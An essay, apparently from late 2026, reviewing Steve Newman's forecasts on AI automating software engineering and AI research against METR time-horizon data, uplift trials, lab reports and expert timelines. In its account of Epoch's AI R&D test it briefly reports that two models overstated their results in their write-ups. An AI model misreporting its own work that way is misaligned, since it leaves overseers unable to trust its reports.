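The last row uses METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November with a set of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. In 2023 Newman thought AI was unlikely to handle projects of that length by 2027. The figures are consistent with each other, since going from GPT-5's horizon to 40 hours takes 4.1 doublings, or one every 3.6 months over fifteen months.

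All of this assumes that the trend continues. Some people expect it to speed up, reasoning that an AI that can carry out a one-month project must already have nearly all the skills for a two-month one. Newman instead expects each doubling to stay about as hard as the last. With two months, he might spend the first two weeks trying out several designs, or take a course in a new technique, which might not make sense if he had only one month.

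The best test so far mostly supports Newman. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the shape of the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight everywhere else. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but on the longer tasks each doubling in length added about the same difficulty. This can't show what happens with month-long tasks, because only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) would take a person eight hours or more.

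Progress has still sped up. That January update cut METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. This is consistent with Newman's view, because the steps can stay the same size while the labs climb them faster. *METR time horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that the pace would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of the labs' spending on computing. The November figures show little sign of a slowdown yet.

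Cotra's forecasts show how hard it was to keep up with AI progress. In January 2026 she guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be above 40. Claude Opus 4.5 was then at about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about twelve, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66. By March, Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, her forecast already felt "much too conservative", and she raised it to more than 100 hours. A 40-hour work week is at the top of her January range and well short of her March guess. The new tasks differ slightly from the ones she was forecasting, so they can't cleanly test either guess.

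The exact horizons are uncertain, but this has only a small effect on the forecasts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but never moved the doubling time by more than 10%. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 changes the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by about four months.

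A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times also come from people who are new to the work, like a freelancer or a new hire. In 2023 Newman suggested a harder milestone, in which an AI would have to complete 80% of real tasks of a given length, measured by the time they would take an engineer who already knew the codebase. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's latest update includes more open-ended work, and that models are still weaker on tasks that need judgement.

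Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is huge. From other benchmark scores, he estimates the best model's METR-style horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours for 80% success. That is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes he derives from OpenAI's data on its own research work, and 177 times the figure of about 9 minutes for Google.

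I wouldn't take the ratios literally, because an 80% threshold is very sensitive to bad tasks. If more than a fifth of the tasks people give an agent are impossible as stated, no model can reach 80% at any task length.

### One bit per project

Newman says that training on success or failure yields about one bit per attempt. This is a bigger problem for long projects, because a work month has room for about 10,000 one-minute tasks but only one month-long task. A pass or fail result also conveys at most one bit, and only when the two outcomes are equally likely. A model that succeeds at 1% of its month-long projects would get about 0.08 bits per attempt.

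The obvious reply is that a lab doesn't have to wait a month for each bit, because a month is how long the project would take a person. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, a month-long project would take 33 hours, so one copy running day and night could make 22 attempts in a calendar month, and a lab can run thousands of copies.

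But if the agent is also five times faster on the one-minute tasks, the same amount of computing still produces about 10,000 short results for each long one. Newman's argument therefore holds as a claim about how much computing the training takes. Developers can reduce that amount by grading a project in pieces, with hundreds of separate tests, but this rewards only what tests can check, so it doesn't improve maintainability. Agents may also need little training on long projects if skills from shorter ones carry over. Horizons have grown about seventeenfold since GPT-5, so the shortage of bits hasn't stopped progress yet.

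### How agents changed his own work

By November 2025 Newman was less sure that full automation of software engineering was years away, a view he had recently repeated. He had heard about small teams that seemed to get faster every week. "My confidence is shaken, but not yet broken," Newman (2025) wrote in *Hyperproductivity*. People on these teams leave the direct work to agents and spend their time using the agents' tools to improve those same tools. Liu Xiaopai, a programmer in Beijing who works mostly alone, reported more than $1 million a year in profit from one or two dozen products. While he slept, Claude would come up with 10,000 possible web addresses for a new product and check which were available. At Microsoft, a team was using a toolkit called Amplifier to build Amplifier.

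Newman had several reasons for caution. As far as he knew, all the projects were small and new, whereas most developers spend their time extending large, old systems. The teams were also choosing work that suited their tools. And the people on them might be exceptional, as small teams have sometimes had great success before. Instagram, for example, had only 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. He said signs of a broader change would include use on large projects and a shift from home-made toolkits to ready-made ones.

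He soon gave a small example of the second sign himself. In Cognitive Revolution's *Vibe-Coding an Attention Firewall, w/ Steve Newman, creator of The Curve*, a 2026 interview, he says he is building about 15 personal projects with Claude Code and the ready-made Superpowers toolkit. One of them collects his email and chat messages, asks a language model whether each is urgent, and shows him only the urgent ones on a second monitor. The code is in TypeScript, a language he doesn't know, and he never looks at it. He has also had to unlearn a career-long habit of thinking a problem through before building anything. He now thinks it is usually better to build something right away, get it wrong, throw it away and start again.

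Newman wouldn't work this way on everything. His last big engineering job was to replace the data storage and query engine under a security company's main product, shortly before the company went public. The system took in billions of events a day, perhaps trillions, and nobody understood all of it. He told the interviewer he still wouldn't let agents write that production code in this style, though he wondered whether that would change in a year or two. But he would happily have had them answer a hundred questions about how customers used the data, because a wrong answer wouldn't bring the service down.

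Newman's view has changed since 2023. He counts investigating a system that nobody fully understands as engineering, and he would now delegate much of that work to AI. He would not delegate work where a mistake would be serious and hard to notice.

### What happens in real work

Developers' own impressions are a poor guide to how much AI helps them. In a METR trial from early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

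METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, suggested that AI saved developers time. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. Many participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. Such trials get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because they require people to work without it.

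METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by giving every participant an AI model and varying which one. Participants had eight working hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot on one task with an easily measured goal, the kind of work where AI does best.

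Agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, and they still fall short in an ordinary workplace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its own staff.

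## Whether AI can automate AI research, and how soon AGI could follow

### The 2023 exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo

An AI that could do an engineer's whole job would be especially valuable to AI companies, because it could help build its successor. This possibility was behind Newman's debate with Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2023. In *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues had just spent three hours discussing when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of the time. Kokotajlo gave a median estimate of four years, Cotra 13, and Ege Erdil, from the research group Epoch, 40.

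Kokotajlo based his case on how much of OpenAI's research was coding. He guessed that the company could improve its algorithms about ten times faster with an AI that worked like a remote engineer and thought at ten times human speed. This wouldn't make chips arrive sooner, but he thought better algorithms accounted for about half of recent progress. He expected labs to have AI engineers well before other businesses, because a lab can put up with a tool too rough to sell to customers. Once AI reached full human level, he expected research to go about 10 times faster, then quickly 100 and 1,000 times faster.

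He also replied that what Newman considered memory hacks, such as searching a database of old notes, might work well enough after a few years of tinkering. He thought a lab could train a model without huge numbers of long projects, using perhaps 100 trillion short examples and at most 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds (about 12 days) each.

Newman took a week-long software project as his test. He doubted that workarounds or another round or two of scaling would supply the memory and exploration that such a project needs. Labs had enormous amounts of finished text, but no comparable record of how people think through a week of work. He suspected that debugging complex code was "AGI-complete", meaning it takes such a mix of skills that only a general AI could do it well.

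Newman also accused Kokotajlo of neglecting Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo replied that the law applies to plans and not to trends, and that nobody halves the slope of a solar power graph because projects run late. Newman accepted this for longer forecasts, but he thought the shortest ones were plans, since they relied on a series of imagined steps all going well.

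Kokotajlo had written out one such series. By late 2025, agents that kept learning from millions of customers would roughly double the productivity of AI researchers. In early 2026 one lab's AI would do nearly all of its research, and superintelligence would follow in the third quarter. He offered this as a scenario for debate, but he gave AGI by 2027 a 50% chance, compared with Cotra's 20% and Erdil's 6%. The third quarter of 2026 has passed without superintelligence, so Newman was right to expect delays.

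Newman himself called it "highly unlikely" that AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs within four years. He also thought it unlikely that three weaknesses raised on Erdil's side of the discussion would be fixed well enough for practical use by 2027: models lost coherence over long chains of thought, struggled to debug complex code, and had poor intuitions about which research directions were promising. He wouldn't confidently say the same about 2030.

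The four years run until November 2027, but METR's latest time horizons are already evidence against his forecast about the week-long project, even though models still lack the built-in memory he thought they needed. He was right that the labs would have to find new training techniques, but they found an important one, the training behind reasoning models, within about a year. His forecast about remote jobs still looks likely to hold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that the company's best model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test made from real freelance projects.

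### Why self-improvement might level off

Newman had set out his doubts about runaway progress earlier that year in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. In his example, a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets invests $5 million in a process that is 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than 16 years to recover its investment and can't use the savings to fund ever more research. AI that improves AI could hit the same problem if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

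He estimated that having AI do half the tasks in AI research would be loosely like doubling the staff, and having it do 90% would be like having ten times as many people. For full automation he guessed a factor of 100. A lab might run 140,000 AI researchers around the clock, with the capacity of about a million people, whereas he expected about 10,000 people to have contributed to the first such system. But the lab wouldn't have 100 times as many chips, so it couldn't test most of the AI researchers' ideas. Human-written text would also become less useful for training as AI passed human level.

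The forecaster Tom Davidson had already put this question into a model, which Newman worked through in the comments. It depends on a number r. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles r times. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that the rate of research rises in step with efficiency. Then:

time for the next doubling / time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

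If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and progress slows down. If r is 2, each takes about 71% as long, and progress keeps speeding up until something else limits it. Davidson thought there was a 65% chance that r was above 1, and guessed that the acceleration would last until software was 100 to 1,000 times more efficient.

Newman expected a weaker effect. Labs would need time to reorganise around AI, and the last tasks left for people might be ones only senior researchers could do, so freeing up everyone else wouldn't help much. He also complained that Davidson had ignored the computing power needed for training, then reread the report and admitted this was its most prominent variable. His main claim, that an explosion isn't inevitable, is hard to dispute but gives little idea of whether or when one will happen.

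### A slow scenario and a fast one

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from January 2025, Newman sets out the slowest path to AGI he could make a good case for, leaving aside catastrophes and a deliberate pause, and the fastest he could describe "with a straight face".

In the slow scenario, reasoning models keep improving, but only on neat problems with clear answers. Agents mostly disappoint, and pundits are still announcing the "Year of the Agent" well after 2030. AI speeds up the work of the labs' own researchers by only a factor of two, because of Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction p of a job s times faster, then:

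overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Even if AI does half the job instantly, the whole job goes only twice as fast. By 2035 AI is at least as much a part of daily life as smartphones. It has disrupted some big companies and job markets, but the world is still recognisable.

In the fast scenario, computing power can replace both human data and human talent. Models generate their own training data, and AI finds better algorithms, which makes room for more experiments. For a while AI is superhuman at mathematics and coding but still poor at setting a research agenda. The labs search for a way past this without a clear direction, but they run many experiments very quickly, and some lead to lucky discoveries. Later breakthroughs give AI continuous learning, better use of notes and outside information, and a way to handle messy work. Newman admits he has "no clear idea" how the breakthrough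 on messy work could happen quickly.

He still struggled to imagine AGI before the end of 2028. Getting from GPT-4 to o3 had taken roughly two years, and he counted one major breakthrough in that time. He thought AGI would need several more, so it should take at least twice as long, or four years. This argument is rough because it estimates the rate of breakthroughs from a single example. Four years is also a short estimate, since three more breakthroughs at the same rate would take six years, until the end of 2030. He allowed for an earlier date if the labs got lucky with breakthroughs, small advances in training suddenly produced large gains in skills like planning, and algorithms became efficient very quickly.

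On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on "more or less all of them in 2026".

| Newman's indicator | Record by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning improves, including on tasks without clear answers | AI did much of the work on the Riemann proof and does well on professional tasks in GDPval, but agents running shops showed poor strategy | Mostly met |
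| AI works outside a tidy chat, for example by drafting a campaign from company files | Agents can search files and email, but none of Hong's six models met Epoch's standards on its daily work | Partly met |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and is harder to trick | In early 2026 Newman thought agents weren't ready for scammers | Doubtful |
| People widely use agents for work lasting several hours | Agents became normal in programming, but are less reliable elsewhere | Met for programming |
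| Users give AI longer and longer tasks | Programmers hand over substantial projects | Met for programming |
| AI spreads beyond early adopters and fits in like a new hire | Revenue has grown very fast, but AI still doesn't learn a job as a new hire does | Partly met |
| A larger model brings broad gains, preferably by the end of 2025 | Models improved sharply in late 2025, but it's unclear how much of this was due to size | Probably met |
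| Spending on data centres keeps multiplying | Companies kept spending more | Met |
| At least one breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning models | No clear example, and continual learning is arriving in pieces | Not met |

By Newman's own test, AI isn't quite on the fast path. But the slow scenario has been less accurate. In that scenario, AI finds problems especially hard if they take people more than a few hours, but leading models can already handle problems well beyond that length.

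Agents became useful to programmers without the breakthroughs on Newman's checklist, which casts some doubt on it. The labs may need fewer breakthroughs than he thought, or the breakthroughs may matter mainly for the work that agents still do badly.

Revenue can support either view. In spring 2026 Newman put the combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion a year. He thought this was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but extraordinarily low if models could do everything their benchmark scores suggested.

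### Doing research and choosing it

Newman said the most important indicator was how much AI speeds up AI research, but he doubted outsiders would be able to see it. Anthropic has since given METR access to some internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check these estimates properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

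In Newman's slow scenario, the labs had also achieved a factor of two, but no more than that, by 2035. He was describing how fast researchers work, while METR estimated how fast models improve, but Anthropic seems to have achieved something similar nine years earlier.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The rise may understate the agents' improvement if researchers assigned harder tasks as they came to trust them more.

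These results are much weaker than the 40-hour horizons on METR's benchmark, since OpenAI's agents succeed just under half the time on real tasks about a tenth as long. Wiblin counts the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting, and the gap clearly exists inside the labs too.

The agents are still valuable. In 2023 Newman doubted that coding tools would speed up AI research much, because labs short of junior-level coding could hire more junior coders. OpenAI's median researcher now uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The company pays less than list price for its own models, but few labs would hire $600,000 worth of junior help a year for every researcher. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, writes that 2026 was the year working with agents took off at OpenAI,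 as it did almost everywhere else.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts that AI progress will be a good deal faster in 2026 than in 2025, partly because more useful AI speeds up AI research. Its author had previously expected progress to be a bit slower than in 2025. However, the software tasks it discusses are ones where the result is easy to check.

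AI is much less impressive when it has to come up with the research. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew about the human method, did better but still didn't match it. The comparison is demanding, because Epoch chose a method that had worked, and most human researchers wouldn't have invented it either.

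In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are too few to give a success rate, but they show that an agent can complete a project and still fail to produce research that an expert would accept.

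Part of the problem may be poor judgement about which ideas are worth trying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* reports Sarah Wang's rerun of the test in November, in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the newer models may not be worse, but there is no sign that judgement has improved along with coding.

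This supports Newman's 2023 doubts about AI's research intuitions, although Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof shows that it can have good ideas.

Kokotajlo anticipated this gap in 2023, when he argued that AI without good research taste could still speed up research a lot by taking over the engineering. The evidence so far supports him, but Amdahl's law limits the speedup. If choosing experiments and interpreting the results takes up a fifth of the work and AI can't help with it, research can't go more than five times faster. Labs could get past this limit in two ways. AI might get better at judging research as a side effect of getting better at engineering, or, as in Newman's fast scenario, labs might run so many experiments that they need less judgement. Running that many experiments would take a lot of chips, which Newman expected to be the bottleneck.

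### How the dates compare

Forecasts have swung a lot since Newman wrote his scenarios. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a period of scepticism about short timelines in 2025, after which many experts suddenly predicted in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace a lab's entire coding staff, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, akiranin quotes a bolder forecast by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder.

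The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is far more cautious. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI that replaces a lab's whole coding staff | Median of mid-2028 |
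| Jack Clark, 2026 | AI that could build its own successor with no human involved | At least 60% likely by the end of 2028 |
| Newman, January 2025 | AGI by his 95% definition | Hard to imagine before the end of 2028 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median of 2050 |

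Many of these forecasts could be right together. An AI could write all of a lab's code in 2028 and still fall far short of Newman's definition. The panel's milestone leaves out most physical work, which makes it easier than his. But it also requires AI to beat very good professionals in every occupation it covers, so one difficult occupation could delay it for years. The medians also leave out the possibility that AI doesn't reach the milestone this century.

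Differing definitions don't explain all of the roughly twenty-year gap. If AI that automates AI research quickly becomes superhuman at everything else, as Kokotajlo expects, the milestones in the table should come close together. The panel's dates make more sense if each kind of work has its own obstacles. So far, progress has been only somewhat slower than Kokotajlo's side predicted. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with colleagues in 2025, AI takes over AI research and then improves explosively. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that actual progress is about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

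In spring 2026 Newman still considered it an open question whether rapid progress in coding would lead to full automation of AI research, or whether that would also need "softer" skills. He argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect something more complicated make much the same predictions until very capable AGI arrives. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, objected that careful experiments could distinguish the two views sooner, and Newman agreed to soften his claim.

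Newman had changed his mind about the longer term, however. In 2023 he argued that an AI explosion might never happen. When a reader asked in 2026 why he was almost certain of a singularity within a few decades, he didn't dispute the description and pointed to an essay giving his reasons.
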